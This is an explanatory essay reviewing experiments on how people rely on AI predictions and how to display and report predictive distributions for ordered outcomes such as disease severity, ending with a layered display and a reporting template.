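A person relies on a model appropriately if they follow it when that improves the decision and depart from it when it does not. In theory, seeing the distribution should help. Suppose patients like A and B are equally common, and a doctor's own grade is right 60 percent of the time for both. The model's "3" is right 80 percent of the time for A and 30 percent for B, or 55 percent overall. A doctor who sees only the "3" cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart, so they do better to ignore the model. With the distributions, the doctor can follow the model for A and their own judgement for B, and be right 70 percent of the time.

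This doctor reads the distributions correctly, believes them and knows how accurate their own grades are. Experiments are needed to find out whether real users come close to that.

### What counts as appropriate reliance

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two standards for appropriate reliance that researchers often confuse. Under the "outcome-graded" standard, people should accept advice that turns out to be correct and reject advice that doesn't. Under the "strategy-graded" standard, they should follow the model whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. A doctor who follows the model for B and happens to be right meets only the first standard. The second is a fairer test of a distribution, because users can learn from a distribution what to expect but not what will happen.

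Outcomes are easier to measure, however. Participants make a decision, see the model's advice and decide again. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, the informative cases are those where the person's first decision is right and the model's advice is wrong, or the reverse. If the two agree, the final decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the model.

A high rate of rejecting wrong advice does not by itself show good judgement, because someone who ignored the AI completely would reject all of it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment with dermatologists. In 1,384 decisions the doctor began wrong and the AI was right, and the doctors switched to the right answer in only 10 percent of them. In another 569 decisions the doctor began right and the AI was wrong, and the doctors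 kept their answer 86 percent of the time. Across both groups the final answer was right in 626 of 1,953 cases, whereas following the AI every time would have given 1,384 right answers.

A person can agree with a model without relying on it appropriately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice, and separates this from the ability to tell good advice from bad. In the example above, a doctor who follows the model for a random half of patients is right 57.5 percent of the time, while a doctor who follows it just as often, but only for A, is right 70 percent of the time.

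Reported trust is an even less direct measure of decision quality. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing the AI's uncertainty raised their average trust rating from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement if the outlines deserved more trust, but they could also mean that the physicians accepted wrong outlines more quickly.

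### The rent experiment

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, ran an early direct test of how people respond to a full posterior predictive distribution. They asked 95 participants, mostly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from an apartment's floor area and number of bedrooms. The model was a linear regression fitted to 75 real listings. After a tutorial on reading distributions and three practice apartments, each participant estimated seven rents, once before seeing the model's prediction for that apartment and once after.

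Each participant saw one of five displays. The mean was the same in all of them, and a label marked it as the model's prediction:

- the prediction alone
- a normal curve with a standard deviation of $80
- a normal curve with a standard deviation of $250
- a right-skewed curve with a standard deviation of $250
- a curve with two equal peaks, also with a standard deviation of $250, and very little probability on the prediction itself

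Participants should respond differently to these displays. Suppose a participant's own estimates have a standard deviation of $250 and their errors are unrelated to the model's. If they weight their own estimate and the model's by precision, they should move 91 percent of the way to the model's prediction after seeing the narrow curve, but only halfway after seeing the wide one.

Participants who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the model. But those who saw any of the other three curves ended up at least as close as those who saw no distribution, even when the curve had two peaks and the model's stated answer lay in the gap between them. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty effectively persuades people to agree with a model, whatever the distribution's shape or width.

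That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The test of whether the final distances differed among the five groups gave p = 0.07, with about 19 people per group. It tests for any difference among the groups, not specifically for one between seeing no distribution and seeing some distribution. The amount by which participants changed their estimates did not differ significantly (p = 0.17). The tutorial may also have affected the results. Everyone read it, so even the participants who later saw only a number knew that the model could be very uncertain, but they couldn't tell how uncertain it was.

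The experiment also cannot show whether agreeing with the model was wise. The researchers drew the distributions by hand to get the shapes they wanted, so the spread carried no information about the model's real errors. They defined the true rent of each of the seven apartments as the model's own prediction and paid a $30 bonus to the three participants whose estimates were closest to it, so copying the model was the best strategy under every display.

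Even with honest scoring, the midpoint between two peaks can be a reasonable answer. As with the middle levels for patient C, every price between two narrow, equal peaks has nearly the same expected absolute error. A participant who knew the area and thought the higher peak twice as likely should have moved close to it, but the experiment would have counted this as a failure to agree. A guess midway between two plausible rents also does little harm, whereas a treatment for moderate disease may suit neither a patient with a harmless condition nor one with a grave one.

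Participants who reported more trust in the model tended to change their estimates more (p = 0.08), but their final estimates were not clearly closer to the model's. Similarly, the 67 participants who had lived in the area started with estimates closer to the model's and changed them less, but their final estimates were about as far from the model's as everyone else's.

### Probabilities that help with yes-or-no questions

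*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) measured whether people answered correctly. In the first experiment, 445 online participants each made 40 yes-or-no judgements about people described in census, credit or school records, such as whether a student would pass. Participants saw no AI output, a prediction alone, or a prediction with its probability, and they learned the right answer after every case.

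Seeing the AI's bare prediction raised participants' accuracy a good deal, and adding the probability raised it a little more (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, the second gain was about a quarter of the first. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the probability. Only 2 of 150 participants beat the AI with the bare prediction, and only 7 of 148 did with the probability. They had no information that the AI lacked, so they could add little.

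A second experiment, with 600 participants, found no significant difference in accuracy between showing a single probability and showing a distribution (p = 0.60). The outcome was yes-or-no, so the single probability was already the full predictive distribution. The "distribution" in this experiment was the range of probabilities that the model gave to 100 slightly altered copies of the same case. Such a range should not change an immediate choice, so finding no difference is the result one would hope for. The experiment did not test whether people could use five probabilities on an ordered scale, so it is not evidence against showing them the full distribution for ordered outcomes.

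The quality of the probabilities is also less certain than it seems. Marusich and colleagues checked them against the true answers before the experiment, which no one could do in practice. They report that a Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the outcome) of about 0.25 separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones almost perfectly. But even a badly calibrated model would pass this check, because a prediction is wrong when the true answer has a probability below one half, and the squared gap is then above 0.25.

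### Fact-checking with and without a probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which participants classified statements from Wikipedia as true or false. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, when the experiment took place. The researchers recalibrated its probabilities against known answers. Each of the 2,000 participants was assigned 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. In two of the five, the AI classified the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest. The table gives the share of correct classifications and, for comparison, the share achieved by simply copying the AI.

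| Arrangement | Correct, percent |
|---|---|
| People decide, AI probability withheld | 68.9 |
| People decide, AI probability shown | 72.3 |
| People decide, probability reduced to three levels | 72.5 |
| AI decides everything | 73.3 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the probability | 74.9 |

Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than if they had copied it. In a first stage with 1,501 other participants, when the AI gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, people classified it correctly 62 percent of the time, so they had useful information of their own. They went wrong when the AI's probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, where they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

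Agarwal and colleagues trace most of this to overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 16 percent of the statements they rated as certainly true and 29 percent of those they rated as certainly false. In a model of how participants combined the AI's probability with their own evidence, they gave the AI's probability about the right weight and their own evidence too much. That result depends on extra assumptions about people's private information, but the overconfidence is plain in the ratings. Participants also put in less effort when they saw the AI's probability, though the researchers estimate that this did little harm.

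The AI's probability was more useful for deciding who should handle a case than as advice to the person handling it. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. This supports selective prediction, at least for this task. However, the benefit of dividing cases between the AI and people may not last. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of 2026, the best division would barely beat letting the AI decide every case.

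The experiment had no condition in which people saw only the AI's verdict, "true" or "false", so the difference between 68.9 and 72.3 percent measures the combined effect of seeing the AI's prediction and its uncertainty.

### Ordered outcomes in medicine

Studies with ordered outcomes have the same gap. In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), nine ophthalmologists each graded 1,804 retinal images for diabetic eye disease on a severity scale. They worked unassisted, with the model's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap of the image regions that influenced them. The grades were shown as a bar chart of the model's scores for all five levels, which is very close to showing the full predictive distribution.

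According to a summary by the trade publication Ophthalmology 360, the doctors detected 79 percent of cases of moderate or worse disease unassisted, 88 percent with the grades and 89 percent with the heatmap as well. However, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, notes that assistance lowered accuracy for patients without the disease. No group saw only the most probable grade, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the rest of the chart.

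In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms on an ordered scale of suspicion and then reassessed them with an AI's output. They changed the category in 9.7 percent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 percent, usually upward. Some of the change may come from looking twice, since no group reread the mammograms without the AI. If residents become more confident without becoming more accurate, they may be less likely to ask for a second opinion when they need one.

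Stated confidence affects behaviour. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low AI confidence made participants less likely to agree with the AI and slower to decide, but did not significantly change their accuracy. High confidence slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because participants relied too heavily on an AI that was right about 80 percent of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change how much people said they relied on the AI.

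### Hedges on the right cases

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI displayed its confidence made no significant difference. The comparison is between studies that differ in many other ways, and it pools good confidence estimates with bad ones, so the average could easily hide a benefit from good estimates.

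*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) suggests how much the quality of the estimates matters. In its experiment, 210 participants judged recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece to an AI, which then placed a piece on a board the person could not see. With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78 percent of the wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on wrong placements, participants accepted 36 percent of the wrong placements and 74 percent of the correct ones.

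The researchers had put those hedges on placements they knew to be wrong. In another group, they based the hedges on the entropy of the model's own stated probabilities, which barely distinguished wrong placements from right ones (an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.50 is chance). Participants deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions were no better. People seem able to act on a warning, so the problem here was that the model's probabilities were a poor guide to when one was needed. But the participants judged recordings and their choices had no consequences, so the size of the effect may differ in live work.

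### When both are unsure in the same cases

An accurate warning is of little use if the person has no better alternative to the model's prediction. In the opening example, suppose the doctor's own grade is right 60 percent of the time for A but only 30 percent for B. A doctor who sees the distributions does best by following the model for A and using either grade for B, which gives 55 percent accuracy. A doctor who sees no distributions and always follows the model also gets 55 percent. The distribution would still be a reason to send B to a specialist, but it doesn't raise accuracy if the doctor has to decide alone.

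Poelitz and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. This was the right response, but decisions did not improve because people also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. By contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues describe a bird identification task in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In the same study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI again with 73 percent, and the two together with only 69 percent.

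### A model of unknown quality

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows mathematically that shared errors become a worse problem when the user does not know how good the AI is. In the paper's setup, a person has their own estimate of an unknown quantity and also sees an AI's prediction. They know from experience how closely such predictions resemble their own estimates, but not how closely the predictions follow the truth. They look for a rule that uses the AI and has a lower expected squared error than ignoring it, for every level of AI quality they consider possible.

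Under the natural rule, the person adds a small multiple of the surprise in the AI's prediction to their own estimate. The surprise is the part of the prediction that they could not have predicted from their own estimate. But a surprisingly high prediction has two possible explanations. The truth may be higher than the person thought, in which case they should raise their estimate, or an error that both share may have pushed both estimates up, in which case they should lower it.

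Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the AI's errors and their own. Let R² be the share of the variation in the truth that the person's own estimate explains. If all the quantities are normally distributed, a safe rule that moves towards the surprise exists only if

γ < δ(1 − R²)

If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative and the condition holds whenever δ is positive. If the errors are positively related, the condition is harder to meet for an expert than for a novice. With δ = 0.4, γ can be as high as 0.3 for a person whose estimate explains a quarter of the variation, but only 0.1 for one whose estimate explains three quarters. So the people who can safely use an AI that shares their errors are mostly those who know little themselves.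 Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation.

A user who knew the AI's quality could benefit from any surprise that was positively or negatively correlated with the truth. A calibrated distribution could provide part of that knowledge, because its spread describes how large the AI's errors tend to be. But the user needs a reason to believe the distribution, and would have had none with the overconfident language models in the CORDIAL experiments.

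This model's standard is strict because the rule must do at least as well as ignoring the AI at every level of AI quality the person considers possible. Someone who wants only the best average result can average over those possibilities, and may be right to use an AI that fails this condition.

To see whether people and models make similar errors in practice, Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events. Asking the model to reason against the consensus lowered these to −0.34 and 0.50. No other prompting strategy made either correlation negative. For the social science experiments, the cautious rule then cut the squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

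The figure of 0.96 warrants caution. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, but answering "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25, so the data may have a scaling or coding problem. Also, when two sets of forecasts stay near 50 percent, their errors are automatically correlated, because both are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't.

### Learning how good the model is

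Telling people an AI's overall accuracy may not be enough to help them rely on it wisely. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but their own accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8 percent. Explanations of those answers made participants more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8 percent.

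Experience might work better. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analyzed and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, so participants had almost no chance to discover whether predictions stated with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time.

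Combinations of people and AI, measured against the better of the two alone, did 0.34 standard deviations better in conditions with feedback than in those without, though the 95 percent interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Even when the fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw the correct answer after every statement, they gave too much weight to their own evidence.

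## How should the distribution be shown and reported?

Patient B is a good test for any display. The best guess for B is level 3, but there is a 20 percent chance that B will reach level 5, and a busy doctor needs to see both to understand why the hospital escalates.

### Five ways to show patient B

A bar chart gives the probability of each level. Cumulative statements give the probability of each level or worse. A dot display splits the probability into equal shares, here 20 dots worth 5 percent each. For B, these three formats contain the same information:

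| Level | Bar height | This level or worse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | ●●●● |
| 2 | 15% | 80% | ●●● |
| 3 | 30% | 65% | ●●●●●● |
| 4 | 15% | 35% | ●●● |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | ●●●● |

With the bars, the doctor must add 15 and 20 to find the chance of level 4 or worse, and with the cumulative statements, must subtract 35 from 65 to find the chance of exactly level 3. A single cumulative statement, such as "a 1 in 5 chance of level 5", doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the lower levels. A patient with an 80 percent chance of level 1 and a 20 percent chance of level 5 would get the same statement.

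Showing the distribution as dots can hide small risks. The 1.7 percent chance of death in an earlier example would normally get no dot out of 20, and a doctor might take the empty space to mean no risk. It would get one dot out of 50, but the plug-in prediction's 1 in 740 chance would still get none.

An interval leaves out much more information. A and B shared the conformal set "levels 2 to 4", which excludes level 5, but the chance of level 5 is the reason to escalate B. An interval with 90 percent probability doesn't help, because B's would cover the whole scale.

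Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, describe a similar problem with a tool that predicts the stage of breast cancer. If the tool shows 95 percent intervals, the intervals for many healthy patients may include early cancer, and doctors may start to override the tool every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the distribution, might work better here. But for B, that range is levels 2 to 4, so doctors would trust the display more only because it hid the worst outcome. Giving the probability of cancer directly would avoid both problems.

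A doctor who reads a verbal grade, such as "level 3, low confidence", learns that the 3 may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. Patient C could get the same grade. People also interpret the same verbal expression differently, and its meaning can change with the context, according to earlier findings cited in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018).

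### Catching a bus

Fernandes and colleagues tested ten displays on 408 online participants, who each decided up to 40 times when to leave for a bus stop. In one scenario, a participant earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 per minute waiting at the stop. The coins counted towards a cash bonus. After each decision, participants learned when the bus had arrived.

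The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best achievable average. By the end, people who saw a display of 50 dots reached 97 percent of the best payoff, about 5 percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, 4 points lower than in the group that saw only the prediction.

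Cumulative curves, which showed the chance at each minute that the bus was still to come, did almost as well as the 50 dots. Intervals and smooth probability curves did worse. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that dots let people count outcomes instead of comparing areas. This advantage may be smaller on a five-level scale, where each bar can be labeled with its percentage.

How well written statements worked depended on the probability they gave. Participants who read that the bus had an 85 percent chance of arriving at a certain time or later did little better than people with no uncertainty information. Statements with 60 or 99 percent worked nearly as well as 20 dots. Fernandes and colleagues do not conclude that 85 percent is a bad choice in general. A single statement is hard to adapt when the consequences of being late change, since someone going to an important meeting needs a safer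 departure time than someone going to a casual lunch. "A 1 in 5 chance of level 5" is likewise useful to a hospital that acts on level 5, but not to one that acts on level 4 or worse.

### Growing crops

In a farming game on Facebook, a simpler chart did better than the full distribution. *A Systematic Exploration of Uncertainty in Interactive Systems* (Greis, 2017) describes the game, in which players chose crops that needed different amounts of rain over the next one to three days. The forecast took one of four forms: the expected rainfall as text, a line chart with a 90 percent interval, a bar chart with the probabilities of several rainfall ranges, or the full probability curve.

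| Forecast | Winning turns | Average gain | Losing turns | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24.1% | 435 | 47.4% | 174 |
| Line and interval | 17.8% | 448 | 54.4% | 130 |
| Bar chart | 23.5% | 772 | 49.8% | 170 |
| Full curve | 15.8% | 612 | 49.0% | 161 |

If the average gains and losses refer to winning and losing turns, players made about 97 units of game money per turn with the bar chart, 23 with text, 18 with the full curve and 9 with the interval. Players rated the line chart and the bar chart as the most helpful for decisions, but by this estimate they earned far less with the line chart than with the bar chart. The published account, *Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2016), concludes that too much uncertainty information leads people to take unnecessary risks.

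The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Only 44 players took part, in 98 games with 991 turns, and Greis reports no significance tests. Each display had roughly 40 to 60 winning turns, so a few valuable harvests could have changed the averages. The forecasts also overstated the uncertainty. For the next day's rain, the simulated errors had a standard deviation of 0.8, but the displayed forecast used 1.0.

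Even if the result is right, it supports showing the full distribution for an ordinal prediction. The bar chart simplified the rainfall curve by grouping continuous amounts into ranges. A severity scale already has separate levels, so a chart with one bar per level is simple and still shows the full distribution.

### Salting roads

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) asked 51 students to run a road maintenance company. Each night, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salting the roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week. They played three games of 30 nights and received real money for one of them.

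One group of 17 saw only the forecast and learned at the start that the average error would be about 2°F. A group of 19 saw the forecast with its standard error for each night, and a group of 15 saw the forecast, the standard error and the probability of freezing. The average expected profit per game was 14,180 tokens with the forecast alone, 15,590 with the standard error and 15,840 with the probability as well. Showing the standard error also reduced the variance of profit, a measure of risk, by about 30 percent. Adding the probability did not significantly change profit or its variance.

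In principle the probability of freezing was redundant, because the forecast errors followed a bell curve and students could calculate it from the forecast and its standard error. Suppose the forecast for Friday night is 34°F, two degrees above freezing. The penalty on Fridays is 4,000 tokens, so salting is worthwhile if the chance of freezing is above 25 percent. That chance is 16 percent if the standard error is 2°F and 31 percent if it is 4°F. Even without calculating these figures, a student who saw the standard error could tell that the forecast with the larger one was riskier.

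The experiment was also not very sensitive, because the best strategy and a rule of salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have led to different choices on only 11 of the 90 nights. No group saw the probability without the standard error, so the probability might have worked equally well on its own. PR Newswire reported on a later salting experiment with 354 students, by LeClerc and Joslyn, under the headline *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

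On an ordinal scale, error bars cannot replace the probabilities. A patient with probabilities of 0.30, 0, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.05 for levels 1 to 5 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.9, the same as B, so the two patients would have identical error bars. But this patient has a 5 percent chance of level 5, below the hospital's threshold of 10 percent, while B has a 20 percent chance.

### Checking skin and planning shifts

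*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of stating an AI's confidence in a skin cancer check. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 images, saw the AI's answer and then judged again. The answer came with either no confidence figure, the AI's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a statement about frequencies based on the calibrated percentage. The AI's answer was correct for 12 of the 15 images.

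When participants initially disagreed with the AI, only those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher. But the frequencies did not protect them from wrong advice. Participants who had been right and then saw a wrong AI answer switched to it in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and in 8 of 18 with no confidence figure, a difference that was not significant. The AI's raw confidence was 94 percent for one of its three errors, and no display format can correct misplaced confidence.

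Frequencies also may not have caused the better pattern of switching. When the AI's calibrated confidence was 72 percent, participants read that it would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. But if the confidence is calibrated, 72 of 100 cases with that confidence should be benign. Cao and colleagues got 51 by squaring 0.72. Squaring exaggerates differences in confidence, since 90 percent becomes 81 cases in 100 and 60 percent becomes 36. Participants may have responded to these larger gaps. A plainer statement, such as "of 100 patients like this one, about 20 reach level 5", would avoid the problem, but the experiment did not test one.

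Intervals caused problems in a study of hospital staff, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent. Four nurses and twelve ward managers or their assistants tried it with and without shaded bands showing the 95 percent intervals.

With the bands, participants scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at finding the days on which they needed to change the staffing. They scored only 0.38 at finding the days with the lowest uncertainty about care needs, and 0.31 at finding the days with the highest uncertainty about absences. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest, even after reading an explanation.

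Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 on a seven-point scale without the bands and 3.94 with them. Lower confidence may be appropriate if a forecast is uncertain, but confidence was not significantly related to how well participants answered the questions. They found the days that needed changes about equally well with and without the bands.

One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Many participants were looking at the top of the band, which shows how many nurses the ward might need. A planner could use that number more easily than the band's width, and stating the chance that a shift will be short of staff might be better still. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend written warnings when uncertainty is high, details on demand, and suggested actions, such as planning spare staff. They have not yet tested these changes, and their study showed uncertainty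 only as bands.

### Too much information and too much precision

One objection to showing the full distribution, raised by some of the hospital staff, is that it gives people too much to take in. Han, in *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, notes that much of the research on numerical forecasts tests choices between two options, and that the benefit of the forecasts may disappear when more options make the choice take more mental effort.

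The format of a display may matter more than the amount of information in it. In a survey by Greis, 90 people rated 12 displays of a rain forecast. How easy they found a display was barely correlated with how much uncertainty information it contained (−0.08), but was correlated with how familiar it was (0.61). A bar chart of probabilities scored 3.7 out of 5 for ease, compared with 2.9 for a cumulative curve and 2.4 for a list of quantiles in words. People can still learn to use a less familiar format, as they did with cumulative curves in the bus experiment.

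Another objection is that exact probabilities suggest false precision. That is a good reason to round them instead of printing "19.7 percent", but a point prediction has the same problem. Fernandes and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate the precision of bathroom scales. A bare "3" for patient B is more misleading than five rounded probabilities, because it doesn't show that the 3 is probably wrong.

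Whole percentages are precise enough for most levels, but they would round a 0.4 percent chance of death to zero. "About 1 in 250" is better. If the data leave a tail probability very uncertain, a range shows that uncertainty better than a single number, as with the 0.03 to 2.8 percent for the top level in an earlier example.

Layered reporting can meet both objections. The display starts with what the user needs for the decision and leaves the rest for those who ask. For B, it could have three layers:

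1. **Best guess:** level 3 (30 percent).
2. **Probability that matters for the action:** a 1 in 5 chance of level 5. The hospital escalates above 1 in 10.
3. **On request:** a bar chart with the probabilities of all five levels.

The best guess and the probability of level 5 should appear together. If doctors had to click to see that probability, those who stopped at "level 3" would treat B like A. The full chart is for users who care about another tail, or who want to know whether the distribution has one peak or two. If the modeller doesn't know which action the user is considering, the chart should be visible from the start.

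None of these experiments tested all three layers together, so the case for using all three is partly an inference. In a pilot of the bus experiment, people performed similarly whether or not the display also gave the most probable arrival time, which is some evidence that adding a best guess to a distribution does no harm.

### A reporting template

A doctor needs the short version on the screen, but whoever approves or audits the model needs a fuller record. The table below shows this record for B, assuming a Bayesian model. The calibration figures are invented for illustration.

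| What to report | Patient B |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of all levels | Level 1: 20%; level 2: 15%; level 3: 30%; level 4: 15%; level 5: 20% |
| Point prediction and reason | Level 3, the median, because it minimises the expected absolute error (1.1 levels) |
| Relevant tail probability | 20% for level 5; the threshold for escalation is 10% |
| Calibration evidence | **Illustrative:** of 400 earlier patients with a predicted risk of level 5 near 20%, 76 (19%) reached it without escalation; 95% interval 15% to 23% |
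| Parameter uncertainty | Included; the probabilities are averages over the posterior |

The reason for choosing a point prediction is worth recording, even for B, whose mean, median and mode are all 3. The cancer patient's mode was "mild" and median was "moderate", so the grade depended on which one was reported. Without the recorded reason, an auditor could not tell whether two grades differed because the patients differed or because the grades were chosen by different rules.

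The developer should give calibration evidence for the tail that the hospital acts on. A user could not tell from "85 percent accurate" whether a predicted 20 percent risk of level 5 is really 5 percent. The developer should also name the hospital and period the cases came from, so that a user can judge whether those cases resemble the new patient.

Few machine-learning models express parameter uncertainty, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, so readers should not assume that the probabilities include it. If B's probabilities came from a plug-in prediction, the last entry should read "not included", with a warning that the true risk of level 5 may be higher than 20 percent.
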